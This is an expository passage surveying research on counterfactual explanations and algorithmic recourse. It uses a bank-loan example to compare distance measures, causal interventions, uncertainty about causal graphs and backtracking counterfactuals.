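When both features are measured in dollars, the balance has to change by 5,000 and the salary by 25,000, so the balance change is smaller. If the bank records salaries in thousands of dollars, the salary only has to change by 25, so the salary change is smaller, even though the applicant and the bank's rule are the same. Counting the features that change instead would make the two answers tie with each other and with a balance of a million dollars.

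Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a default:

> d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, meaning the typical gap between a person's value and the median value. Dividing by it cancels the units. If the MAD is 20,000 for salaries and 8,000 for balances, the salary change has a distance of 1.25 and the balance change 0.625, so the balance change again has the smaller distance. The salary change would have the smaller distance only if salaries varied more than five times as much as balances. The distances now depend on the salaries and balances of the bank's other customers, who had nothing to do with this decision. Minimizing the sum of the changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short, whereas minimizing straight-line distance spreads small changes over many features.

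The choice of distance measure had a large effect in a test on law school data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from students' earlier grade averages, entrance exam scores and race. One black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28 had a below-average prediction. Under squared straight-line distance, the student would have needed to be white with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9 to get an average prediction. American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the student would have needed to be white with an exam score of 33.5 and the same grade average of 3.3.

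### Ruling out unrealistic inputs

The basic search can also return inputs that make no sense. The law school data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first counterfactuals contained values such as −0.3 and 0.9. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. In a second test, on diabetes risk, they also limited numeric values to the range of the training data.

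Useful counterfactuals are harder to find for images, because a change too small for people to see can make an image classifier give a completely different label. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, produces an image that meets the definition of a nearest counterfactual but explains little, apparently because it lies slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues therefore consider it at least as important for the new input to be possible as for it to be close to the original.

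Later researchers added further requirements, which *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews. One is diversity, which gives the person several different options. Another is feasibility, which is meant to prevent answers such as telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary. The terms vary between papers. Karimi and colleagues use "plausible" to mean realistic and "feasible" to mean possible to do, while Chou and colleagues use "plausible" for counterfactuals that don't change features such as race and gender.

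That last rule makes sense for advice but can hide discrimination. The law school counterfactuals showed that the network's predictions depended on race, which they could not have done if the search had been barred from changing it. If race changes in the nearest counterfactual, it affected the prediction, but it may still have mattered even if it stays the same. For example, the counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, although the same network made all the predictions.

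### What rerunning the model establishes

The method intervenes on the decision model, as does any rerun of the software with a changed input. Wachter and colleagues compare it to what Pearl calls "mini-surgeries" on equations. Its answers are therefore true of the software, and would be even if the bank's rule were foolish. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who considers Capricorns more trustworthy. "If you weren't a Capricorn, they would trust you less" can be a correct account of that person's beliefs, although star signs have no effect on trustworthiness.

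Counterfactual explanations computed from the decision model alone do not necessarily describe anyone the applicant could become. The counterfactual with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $25,000 describes someone whose balance is $5,000 lower than expected for that salary. Such people may exist, but a raise would not turn this applicant into one of them, because it would also increase the applicant's balance to $32,500.

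Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent. Their defence of this assumption is good for contesting a decision, but much weaker for changing the next one. A person contesting a decision may want to check whether it rested on an error in the data. If a clerk mistyped the balance, correcting it doesn't change the salary, so independence is the right assumption. Wachter and colleagues also doubt that companies could build accurate causal models of how, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect each other, or explain such models to the public.

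The method is also silent about the steps inside the software, so it can't tell the one-stage bank from the two-stage one.

An analyst still learns more from rerunning the model than from correlations in past decisions. If the bank's software used only the balance, better-paid applicants would be approved more often because they save more, and an analyst who compared approval rates might conclude that the software rewards high salaries. Changing only the salary field and rerunning the software would show that salary does not affect the decision.

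LIME, a widely used explanation method, falls in between. It creates many random variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. Such methods compute correlations, as Chou and colleagues say, but LIME's correlations carry causal information about the model because LIME sets the inputs itself, as an experimenter would. Its weakness is that the formula is an approximation. Wachter and colleagues found that local approximations of this kind can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even when there is only one feature. A counterfactual makes a narrower claim, but running the model once can confirm it exactly.

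### Chou and Baron on causal understanding

Chou and colleagues conclude that current counterfactual methods are based on "spurious correlations rather than cause-effect relationships" and so cannot give people causal understanding. They classify only one of the 25 algorithms they list as causal, and that algorithm uses an SCM of the world.

Their conclusion is wrong about the software, though it is a fair warning about the world. A method can establish causes without using Pearl's formalism, since people ran good experiments before he developed it. If changing only the balance field changes the output, the correlation between them isn't spurious.

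In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) reaches a more careful verdict by applying the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause to the decision model itself. Under this definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y while the other variables stay fixed. In Baron's example, a bank refuses a loan to Sara, who is 25 and has an income of 60,000, savings of 20,000 and debts of 200,000. It would have approved her if her income or her savings had been 4,000 higher, or if she had been six years younger. All three features therefore pass Woodward's test.

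Suppose the bank would also have approved Sara if she had no debts. Her debts are then a cause of the refusal too, but a search for the nearest counterfactuals would leave them out because clearing 200,000 is such a large change. Baron concludes that the method always gives some causal information but can't guarantee all of it. Anyone who suspects discrimination needs the full list of causes, and a bank could choose a distance measure that keeps race out of the nearest counterfactuals.

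Baron's positive result needs a qualification when a counterfactual changes several features. Baron treats them as a single variable and calls each feature part of a cause. Suppose a counterfactual raises the applicant's balance to 30,000 and also changes their star sign, which the bank ignores. Changing both changes the decision, so the star sign would count as part of a cause. Halpern's definition avoids this by requiring that no smaller set of changes be enough to change the decision. An exact search that minimizes the sum of the changes also avoids it, because a useless change adds distance, but a search that minimizes the largest single change does not.

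Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one with every cause of the decision and one with practical counterfactuals. To find every cause, the analyst would have to test each combination of features at every possible value. The six features in Sara's application form 63 combinations, but 20 features would form more than a million. Baron leaves open whether the computation is practical.

### Karimi's theorems

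Amir-Hossein Karimi, who led the work on the loan example, has since made a much stronger claim. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the ground truth, which is the causal model of the system in question. The argument covers six questions:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| The data | What explains their distribution? What factors generate them? |
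| The decision model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? |
| A decision | Why did the model make it? Why would it differ for another input? |

Karimi defines an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true SCM predicts. One theorem is that the true SCM is sufficient to answer all six questions. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an SCM determines all observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities. The other theorem is that the true SCM is necessary, meaning that any model with a different equation, or a different distribution of background factors, gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

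The proof of necessity assumes that any two different SCMs give different answers to at least one of the six questions. This leaves little to prove, since a wrong model must then give a different answer to some question, and a different answer is by definition inaccurate. The assumption is also false for SCMs in general. If U is a fair coin, the equations Y := U and Y := not U differ only in which side of the coin we call 1, so they give the same answer to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about Y.

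Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and compares them to the theory of the best possible classifier, which nobody can build but researchers can aim for. That is a reasonable use for a definition, but it doesn't show that someone with one question needs the whole SCM, because the theorem establishes only that a wrong model fails on at least one of the six. A model that gets the savings rate wrong can still correctly predict what the bank's software does with a balance of 30,000.

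A decision model that someone can run as a program supplies its own causal model, since each line of code computes a value from earlier values, much as the equations of an SCM do. An analyst who sets the inputs and runs the program observes P(Y | do(X)) directly, because no hidden factor chose those inputs and the output can't have caused them. This answers the claim in Karimi's proof that without causal information we could only estimate P(Y | X) from data, where hidden common causes or reverse causation might mislead us.

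This reply doesn't contradict the theorems, because the true causal model is available in this case. But it makes them matter much less in practice, since nobody has to discover the model from data. Karimi partly concedes the point, describing research on the internal workings of neural networks as "successful, exact causal discovery", but adds that people can't follow billions of tiny steps. Someone still has to group those steps into concepts that people understand. The reply also doesn't help answer questions about the world.

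The true SCM is sufficient in that it contains every difference between the fact and the foil, but it also contains much that the listener already knows or doesn't care about. Choosing what to cite therefore requires further rules, such as Miller's.

### Five types of counterfactual

A nearest counterfactual is only one kind of answer to "why not?". In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties one might want from a method and determine which are compatible. The compatible combinations lead to five types of counterfactual.

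Their example is a program that suggests where to take a friend. It chooses the beach whenever the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. In all other cases, including any friend who likes reading when it isn't hot, it chooses the cinema. Suppose the weather is mild, the friend likes climbing, and the program says "mountains":

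| Type | What it claims about the values E | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No input without E gets this decision | None (for the beach: hot) |
| Sceptical necessary | Replacing E in this input, with anything, changes the decision | Mild; climbing |
| Global sufficient | No input with E gets this decision | Hot; reading; freezing and climbing |
| Sceptical sufficient | E is entirely new to this input, and no input with E gets this decision | Hot; reading |
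| Credulous sufficient | E is entirely new to this input, and putting it in changes the decision | Hot; reading; freezing; skiing |

Nearly all existing methods, including those that search for the nearest counterfactual, produce the credulous type. For the refused applicant, a balance of 30,000 is a credulous reason because it is enough with a salary of 75,000 but not with a salary of 50,000. A balance of 45,000 is further from the applicant's current balance, but it is a sceptical reason because it reaches the threshold at any salary, so it would still be enough if the applicant lost their job.

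Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can have any of seven combinations of properties. For example, no method can always give an explanation, cite only values from the actual input, and guarantee that replacing those values would change the decision. The loan refusal has no such explanation. Raising the salary from 75,000 to 80,000 does not change the decision, and neither does also changing the balance to 26,000.

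They suggest that people would prefer necessary reasons, when these exist, because they are shorter. They base this on earlier psychological research and did not test it. Necessary reasons will be rare for features such as salary, where a tiny change usually makes no difference. All five types count any other decision as a success, so they don't cover questions with a named foil, such as "why a bee rather than a fly?".

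### How hard it is to find the nearest one

Anyone can find the nearest counterfactual for the bank's formula by hand. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects results on how hard this is for other models. Efficient algorithms exist for decision trees and for a single weighted sum with a threshold, like the bank's rule. For ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, and for models that combine the outputs of several others, the problem is NP-complete or at least as hard. Adding a plausibility check can make the problem hard even for the weighted sum, if the check is itself a neural network.

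Artelt and colleagues study a version of Wachter and colleagues' objective that adds the error in the output to a weighted penalty for the change. For neural networks with one hidden layer, they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best possible unless P = NP, where n is the size of the network and p is any polynomial. Most computer scientists think P = NP is false. The same result holds for models that average many decision trees and for those that classify an input by its nearest neighbours. The proofs turn a standard logic puzzle into a decision model, so an algorithm with such a guarantee could also solve the puzzle.

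These are worst-case results for yes-or-no inputs. Artelt and colleagues note that little is known about inputs that can take any value, such as salaries, and that nobody has analysed counterfactuals that use a causal model of the world. Ordinary search methods often find useful answers, and Artelt and colleagues recommend accepting a good counterfactual rather than insisting on the best one.

A company that follows this advice should be careful with the word "nearest". One run of the software can show that a given change would have reversed the decision, but the company may have to rule out an enormous number of alternatives to show that no smaller change would have done so.

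## Advising a person how to change a decision

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to do next as well as why the bank refused. The nearest counterfactual describes an applicant the bank would have approved. Karimi and colleagues argue that this shows people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. Good advice on recourse, meaning actions that would turn the refusal into an approval, has to include each action's side effects, which the search for the nearest counterfactual ignores.

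### The cheapest intervention

Earlier methods treated the difference between the person and the nearest counterfactual as a to-do list. This assumes that changing the listed features leads exactly to the counterfactual, and that a greater distance always means more effort. Karimi and colleagues search over actions instead of inputs:

> minimise cost(A) subject to h(x*) ≠ h(x) and x* = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

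Here x is the person's current features, h is the decision, and A is a set of interventions the person could carry out. The second condition is Pearl's three-step computation. F⁻¹ recovers the person's background factors, and F_A solves the equations with the interventions in place, so x* is the features the person would have afterward, including any changed by side effects. The cost counts only the interventions.

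The loan applicant earns 75,000 dollars and is 25,000 short of the bank's threshold. An extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the sum directly. It also adds 30 cents to the balance, which counts five times, so the sum rises by 2.50 dollars in total. The applicant therefore needs a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = 10,000 dollars, to a salary of 85,000. The balance then rises to 28,000, and the sum just reaches the threshold.

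The nearest counterfactual that changes only the salary raises it by 25,000, to 100,000. The applicant needs a raise of only 10,000.

Adding 5,000 dollars to the balance would also work. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in a simulated population, which makes the deposit about twice as large as the raise. In plain dollars, it is half as large. The choice of measure therefore matters, as the choice of distance did before. If we divide each change by how much its feature varies, the raise is smaller than the deposit whenever salaries vary more than twice as much as balances, whereas the earlier threshold was five times.

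These formulas don't show how hard it would be for this applicant to get a raise. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds constraints to the causal search based on what each individual can change.

A causal model also reveals options that a feature-by-feature search would miss. For example, people can't set their credit score directly, but it can change as a result of other things they do. A search without a causal model would treat the score as fixed, like a person's race.

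The type of action matters too. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 80,000 and asks a relative for the rest. The balance then has to reach 29,000, which is 4,000 more than it is now. But the raise will bring it to 26,500 if the applicant keeps saving as before, so a gift of 2,500 is enough. Karimi and colleagues call this an additive intervention, because the gift adds to the result of the savings equation rather than replacing it. A single action can also change several features, as when a move to a better-paid job raises a person's income but also changes their length of employment.

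### When side effects defeat the advice

Advice that ignores side effects only wastes the loan applicant's effort, since a salary of 100,000 would be more than enough to get the loan. In other cases, such advice fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that wants a better yield from its rice paddy and can mainly choose where to put it. A model predicts yield from features such as altitude and temperature, and the counterfactual explanation is a paddy at a higher altitude with everything else unchanged. But if each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the higher paddy will also be colder, and its predicted yield may not improve. A climate-controlled greenhouse could keep the temperature up, but the advice didn't account for its cost.

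Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a case where one can calculate the shortfall. A lender requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending stays the same, a raise of 0.5 is enough. If the applicant spends a fraction α of any extra income, the raise has to be

> 0.5 / (1 − α)

Someone who spends 80 percent of each raise needs a raise of 2.5, or five times as much, while no raise is enough for someone who spends all of it.

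Suppose a person changes exactly the features that differ in the nearest counterfactual, by exactly the amounts they differ. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, this is certain to lead to the counterfactual if and only if none of those features affects any other feature. The changed features take their new values, and features that don't depend on them stay the same. So if no other feature depends on them, the person arrives at the counterfactual, where the decision is favorable. If some features do depend on them, those will generally change too, so the person ends up somewhere other than the counterfactual, where the decision could be favorable or unfavorable.

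In the loan example, the advice to add 5,000 to the balance has this guarantee because balance doesn't affect salary. The advice to earn 100,000 has no guarantee, although it happens to work. Restricting advice to features without side effects would restore the guarantee but rule out the raise. The other way to restore it is to block the side effects, but then the applicant would have to get rid of the extra 7,500 dollars in savings that came with the higher salary.

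A second proposition is that the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than an action based on the nearest counterfactual. This is nearly true by definition, because the search considers both actions and picks the one that takes less effort. How much effort people would save is a more interesting question.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice using German credit data with four features: gender, age, the amount of credit and the repayment period. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted 1,938 dollars over 24 months, and the decision model classed him as risky. Advice based on the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42 percent less effort than waiting six years.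 Across 50 refused applicants, advice based on the nearest counterfactual took an average of 39 percent more effort than the causal method's when the decision model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. These estimates are only as reliable as the causal equations, which Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data with linear regression and then treated as true.

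### When nobody knows the equations

People rarely know the true causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that advice about features with side effects generally can't be guaranteed to work unless the adviser knows the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data available.

The reason is the same as for the two drug models that no experiment could tell apart. Plečko and colleagues give a similar pair of models for recourse, in which a person has a score of 0.5 and needs at least 1 to be approved. A step such as attending a course would raise the score to 1.5 under one model but leave it at 0.5 under the other. Knowing the approval rule exactly doesn't help the adviser tell which model is correct.

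Without the equations, an adviser can still aim for a high probability of success. Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to do this, both of which assume a known causal graph and no hidden common causes.

The first method treats each feature as an unknown function of its direct causes plus a personal term that follows a bell curve. Instead of choosing one function, it averages over all the functions that might fit the data, using a statistical technique called a Gaussian process. The result is a range of places where the person might end up. The search then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

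> average score after the action ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

where 0.5 is the approval threshold and a higher γ makes the advice safer but more expensive. To see why a margin helps, suppose the bank's adviser is unsure whether the applicant saves 20, 30 or 40 percent of any extra pay. The raise needed is 12,500, 10,000 or about 8,300 dollars respectively, so advising a raise of 10,000 would be a gamble.

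The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It finds people who match the applicant on every feature that the action can't affect, and estimates the average result of the action for that group. In the loan example, a raise affects the balance, so the method can't match people on balance and doesn't account for the applicant's extra 2,500 dollars of savings. If people's extra savings average zero, a typical person needs a salary of 90,000 to reach the threshold. The method would therefore recommend a raise of about 15,000, which is 5,000 more than this applicant needs.

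Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated loan problem with seven features, where they knew the true equations and could check whether the advice would work. These are the results for a simple logistic decision model:

| How the adviser got the equations | Advice that worked | Average cost (% of feature range) |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Fitted straight lines | 19% | 15.4 |
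| Fitted one flexible curve per feature | 41% | 15.6 |
| Averaged over many curves (first method) | 100% | 18.0 |
| Used group averages (second method) | 94% | 23.7 |

The straight-line advice appeared to require slightly less change than the best possible advice, but it usually failed. It did much better with two other decision models, working 80 and 94 percent of the time. In a smaller test that broke the first method's assumption about the personal term, that method's success rate fell to 95 percent, while the second method's was 100 percent. These figures don't guarantee similar results on a new problem, where nobody can check the advice against the true equations.

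### When several causal graphs fit the data

The causal graph may be uncertain too. A correlation between salary and balance doesn't show which affects which. If the arrow ran from balance to salary, a raise to 85,000 would leave the balance at 25,000, and the sum would be only 210,000. A deposit of 5,000 would work either way, as long as a higher balance didn't reduce the salary. Common sense settles the direction here, but often it can't. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings might reduce their debt, or whose debt might prevent them from saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both with slightly more effort.

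Li and colleagues start from a set of graphs that the data can't distinguish and fit equations to each one with a Gaussian process. They then search for advice with two methods. The worst-case method accepts only actions that change the decision under every graph, while the graph-weighted method accepts actions that change it under a chosen share of them. For some people, no action changes the decision under every graph. For example, the only feature a person can change might be an effect of what the decision depends on, rather than a cause. Under a graph where it is an effect, changing it doesn't affect the decision.

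The main tests used 1,000 simulated refusals per setting, with equations fitted to 128 data points. The graph-weighted method required success under 80 percent of the graphs. With three features and linear equations, the two methods performed similarly, and more than 95 percent of the advice from each worked. With 20 features linked in a chain, the results were very different:

| Method | People offered advice | Advice that worked |
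|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 341 | 251 |
| Graph-weighted | 436 | 184 |

The more permissive method advised more people but helped fewer. An action passed if it worked under at least 16 of the 20 candidate graphs, so the true graph could be one of the four under which it failed. Passing under 80 percent of the graphs does not mean an 80 percent chance of success. All 436 of the method's recommendations also passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so passing such a check is weak evidence that a recommendation will work. Someone about to spend a year following the advice may be better off hearing that no reliable advice is available.

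In a simulated loan study, the graph-weighted method was more useful than the worst-case method. It required advice to succeed under only half of the candidate graphs. When applicants could increase their savings directly, both methods found advice for over 90 percent of them. When they couldn't, and there were eight candidate graphs, the worst-case method found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people. The graph-weighted method found advice for 202, and more people succeeded.

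These tests always included the true graph among the candidates and had no hidden common causes, but an adviser in practice can't be sure that either condition holds.

### When circumstances change before the second attempt

Pearl's three-step computation carries the person's background factors over to the hypothetical case unchanged. In practice people reapply weeks or years later, when some of those factors may be different. Plečko and colleagues use the example of a student who skips the teaching assistants' office hours and fails an exam. The score is

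> T := X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where X is 1 for a student who attends office hours, the other three factors vary around zero, and the pass mark is 1. The student scored 0. With the same ability, stress and sleep, attending would have brought the score to exactly 1, so an ordinary counterfactual calculation predicts a pass. But only ability stays the same for the resit. If stress and sleep are drawn afresh, the expected score is still 1 but the actual score could fall on either side of it, so the student has only a 50 percent chance of passing. (This isn't a backtracking counterfactual, because the background factors really do change between the two exams.)

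A student who ignores the advice might also pass the second time after a week of better sleep. Success after following advice therefore doesn't prove that the advice helped.

An adviser needs to know how much of a person's situation will carry over to their next attempt. The loan applicant's extra 2,500 dollars might come from a lasting habit of saving, or just from a repair bill that hasn't arrived yet. Plečko and colleagues show that ordinary records can be enough if the background factors keep the same overall distribution and the adviser makes an assumption about how closely a person's two attempts are related. Records of the same people before and after they acted would let the adviser test that assumption or do without it.

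### Getting accepted and becoming qualified

The bank presumably uses its formula to predict who will repay. Suppose the applicant borrows 5,000 dollars from a relative, leaves it in the account until the bank approves the loan, then returns it. The decision changes, but the applicant is no more likely to repay. The search for a minimal intervention can't rule this out, because repayment isn't one of its variables.

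*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome the model tries to predict. In its example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid with a model that uses their symptoms. Taking cough drops can get an infected visitor past the screening, but the visitor is still infected. Vaccination reduces the actual risk of infection.

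Their method adds the real outcome to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action that makes a good outcome likely enough. As long as every action has some cost, the method only recommends changing causes of the outcome, since changing anything else would be wasted effort. Acceptance then follows if the decision model can recognise the improvement. If the model's average score after the action equals the probability of improvement γ, and it accepts scores above t, then

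> probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the probability of acceptance is at least 0.9.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated or partly simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. On the three datasets that included effects of the outcome as features, nearest counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse got people accepted, but almost nobody's actual outcome improved. In one dataset, about programmers, both methods recommended only polishing the applicant's GitHub profile, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience. Following that advice took more effort, but it was also more likely to get the person accepted when the decision was made by another model that was trained on the same data and about as accurate.

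Whether it is fair to ask the applicant for this extra effort depends on whether the bank or employer is measuring something reasonable. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable. They also treat contesting a decision as a separate goal. Someone turned away from an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid needs to be told about that association, and advice to get vaccinated would hide it. The method also requires more causal knowledge than ordinary recourse, because the adviser has to know what causes the outcome. Those causes are especially hard to identify when the outcome is as vague as being a good employee.

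### When many people follow the advice

Companies retrain their models on new data, which may cover people who acted on earlier advice. Suppose an employer's model favours applicants who are active on GitHub, and rejected applicants learn to install a tool that posts automatic updates every day. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, so the retrained model gives it no weight and again rejects applicants who followed the advice.

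*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines advice as performatively valid if the best possible retrained model would also accept anyone the original model would accept after following the advice, however much of the retraining data comes from people who followed it. If there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail this test for only two reasons. It may recommend changing an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. Or an effect of the outcome may have influenced who received the advice or what it was, which can make the advice fail even if it recommends changing a cause.

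The second problem arises in an example where half of the applicants have a university degree. Applicants also have a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The model accepts everyone who is active, including all the degree holders, 55 percent of whom are qualified.

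The rejected applicants all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, they look exactly like the other degree holders, but only the 18 percent with an autonomy above 0.45 are qualified. Once they make up 20 percent of the training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to 43 percent, below the 50 percent the model requires. The retrained model therefore rejects all degree holders, including those who already had a degree.

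Advice to change causes is safe if we further assume that the relevant background factors are redrawn before the person applies again. It is also safe if we instead assume that these factors stay the same but can be recovered from the observed features, as when they simply add to the effects of known causes.

König and colleagues retrained models on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed advice. In a setting based on real college data, acceptance among these people fell by nearly 80 percent for both nearest counterfactuals and ordinary causal recourse. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance didn't fall in any setting. Because each setting had just one cause and one effect of the outcome, and the researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change, the results show how badly advice can fail but don't measure how often it would.

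*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the cycle of advice and retraining repeats. In its framework, a lender uses a linear scoring rule and recommends the action that maximizes a person's score gain minus the action's cost. The action affects other features, and possibly the person's true creditworthiness, through a known causal graph. The lender then retrains on the changed population. The aim is to find a stable rule, one that retraining would reproduce.

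Avasarala and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a stable rule if people respond weakly enough to the advice. On simulated loan data, the rule settled quickly when responses were weak but did not settle at the three strongest levels tested. On data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every level. The proof guarantees convergence only for responses hundreds of millions of times weaker than some at which the rule settled in these experiments. Rules that accounted for people's responses also predicted the changed population better than a rule that did not, and their advantage grew as responses became stronger.

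The Taiwanese clients never received any advice, so the researchers simulated their responses using a causal graph with strengths estimated by regression. The framework also gives everyone the same advice when the score is linear and the paper's cost formula is used, because the best action then doesn't depend on a person's current features. An applicant who just missed the threshold would get the same recommendation as one who was far from it.

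## Two readings of "if this feature had been different"

The sentence "If the balance had been 30,000 dollars, the bank would have approved the loan" can be read in two ways, depending on how the balance would have reached 30,000. A relative might have paid in the missing 5,000 dollars, and the applicant's salary would still be 75,000. Or the balance might have been higher for the usual reasons, such as a higher salary.

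Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals follows the first reading. It replaces the savings equation and keeps the applicant's background factors fixed. The second reading, called backtracking, keeps the equations and changes the background factors, so if the balance had been different, the applicant's past would have been different too.

### Both readings of the loan example

On the interventional reading, the salary stays at 75,000 and the sum just reaches the bank's threshold of 225,000.

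On the backtracking reading, the balance is still 30 percent of salary plus the applicant's personal amount U₂, so at least one of these must have been different. If only the source of the salary (U₁) varies, the applicant keeps the extra 2,500 dollars, and

> salary = (30,000 − 2,500) / 0.3 ≈ 91,667
>
> sum = 91,667 + 5 × 30,000 = 241,667

If only U₂ varies, it rises to 7,500 and the salary stays at 75,000, as it would after an intervention. There are also infinitely many mixtures:

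| What differs | Salary | U₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the balance | 75,000 | 2,500 (no longer used) | 225,000 |
| Backtracking, only U₂ varies | 75,000 | 7,500 | 225,000 |
| Backtracking, an even mixture | 83,333 | 5,000 | 233,333 |
| Backtracking, only U₁ varies | 91,667 | 2,500 | 241,667 |

The first two rows match because one backtracking solution always agrees with the interventional answer if the equations are invertible, as Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025) prove in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*. An analyst can find this solution by taking the features that an intervention would produce and working out which background factors would have produced them without it.

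The bank approves the loan in every row, but the two readings can also give different decisions. If the balance had been 28,000 because only U₁ varied, the salary would have been 85,000 and the bank would have approved the loan. If the balance had been 28,000 because a relative had paid in 3,000 dollars, the sum would have been 215,000 and the bank would have refused.

### Linking the actual and altered background factors

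To choose among the possible pasts, an analyst needs some measure of how close each one is to what happened. In the first general formal account, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, supply one as a probability distribution, P_B(u* | u). It says how likely each set of altered background factors u* is, given the actual ones u. Combined with the ordinary distribution of background factors, it covers both situations at once:

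> P_B(u*, u) = P(u) × P_B(u* | u)

The computation again has three steps:

1. Update this joint distribution on the actual facts and on the hypothetical one, here a balance of 30,000.
2. Sum over the actual background factors, which leaves a distribution for the altered ones.
3. Solve the original equations with the altered factors.

The analyst has to choose P_B. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that it should favour altered factors close to the actual ones, treat the two situations symmetrically, and let each altered factor depend only on its own actual value. One option makes the probability proportional to exp(−d(u*, u)), where d is a distance such as

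> d(u*, u) = (u₁* − u₁)² / 2σ₁² + (u₂* − u₂)² / 2σ₂²

A larger σ means that the factor could more easily have been different. With σ₁ = 20,000 and σ₂ = 6,000, the most likely explanation of the higher balance is the even mixture in the table, with 2,500 dollars from better pay and 2,500 from extra savings. If the two σs are equal, the most likely salary is only about 76,400.

At one extreme, P_B can draw the altered factors from the whole population, regardless of the actual case. The answer is then the ordinary prediction for a random person with 30,000 dollars in the bank, so we are back at the first level of Pearl's hierarchy.

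Backtracking needs less information from a causal model than intervention does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking answers if the same background factors always produce the same values in both, even if their arrows differ. For example, X may copy U and Y copy X in one model, while Y copies U and X copies Y in the other. Both variables equal U in either model, so backtracking can't show which one affects the other.

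They also suggest that backtracking counterfactuals should be easier to work out from data. This advantage is limited, because data generally don't determine how background factors produce the observed values either. For example, if only the coin that decided treatment may vary, the two drug models that no experiment could tell apart still give different answers about the patient who died, even on the backtracking reading.

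Some hypothetical cases have no backtracking solution. For example, if Y always copies X, no earlier conditions could make them differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined approach in which each equation has a switch that lets something outside the model override it, and the analyst specifies how likely each override is.

### Lewis's objection and how people reason

Philosophers have long been wary of backtracking. Lewis (1979) accepted that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles what they mean. For example, if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he might have used the atom bomb, or he might have used catapults. Either claim can be right in some context, but not both in the same context. But Lewis thought people ordinarily resolve the vagueness so that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. By that standard, it is a mistake to argue that if the present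 were different, the past would have been different.

The standard matters to anyone who defines causes in terms of counterfactuals. Glynn explains that such theories usually treat counterfactual dependence as sufficient for causation, so backtracking would create spurious cases of causation running backward in time. In the loan example, backtracking implies that the applicant's salary would have been 91,667 if the balance had been 30,000, so the balance would count as a cause of the salary.

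Lewis tried to derive the asymmetry from a ranking of possible worlds by their similarity to ours. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that the derivation fails in many ordinary cases involving thermodynamically irreversible processes. This is less of a problem for Pearl's framework, which builds the asymmetry into its equations.

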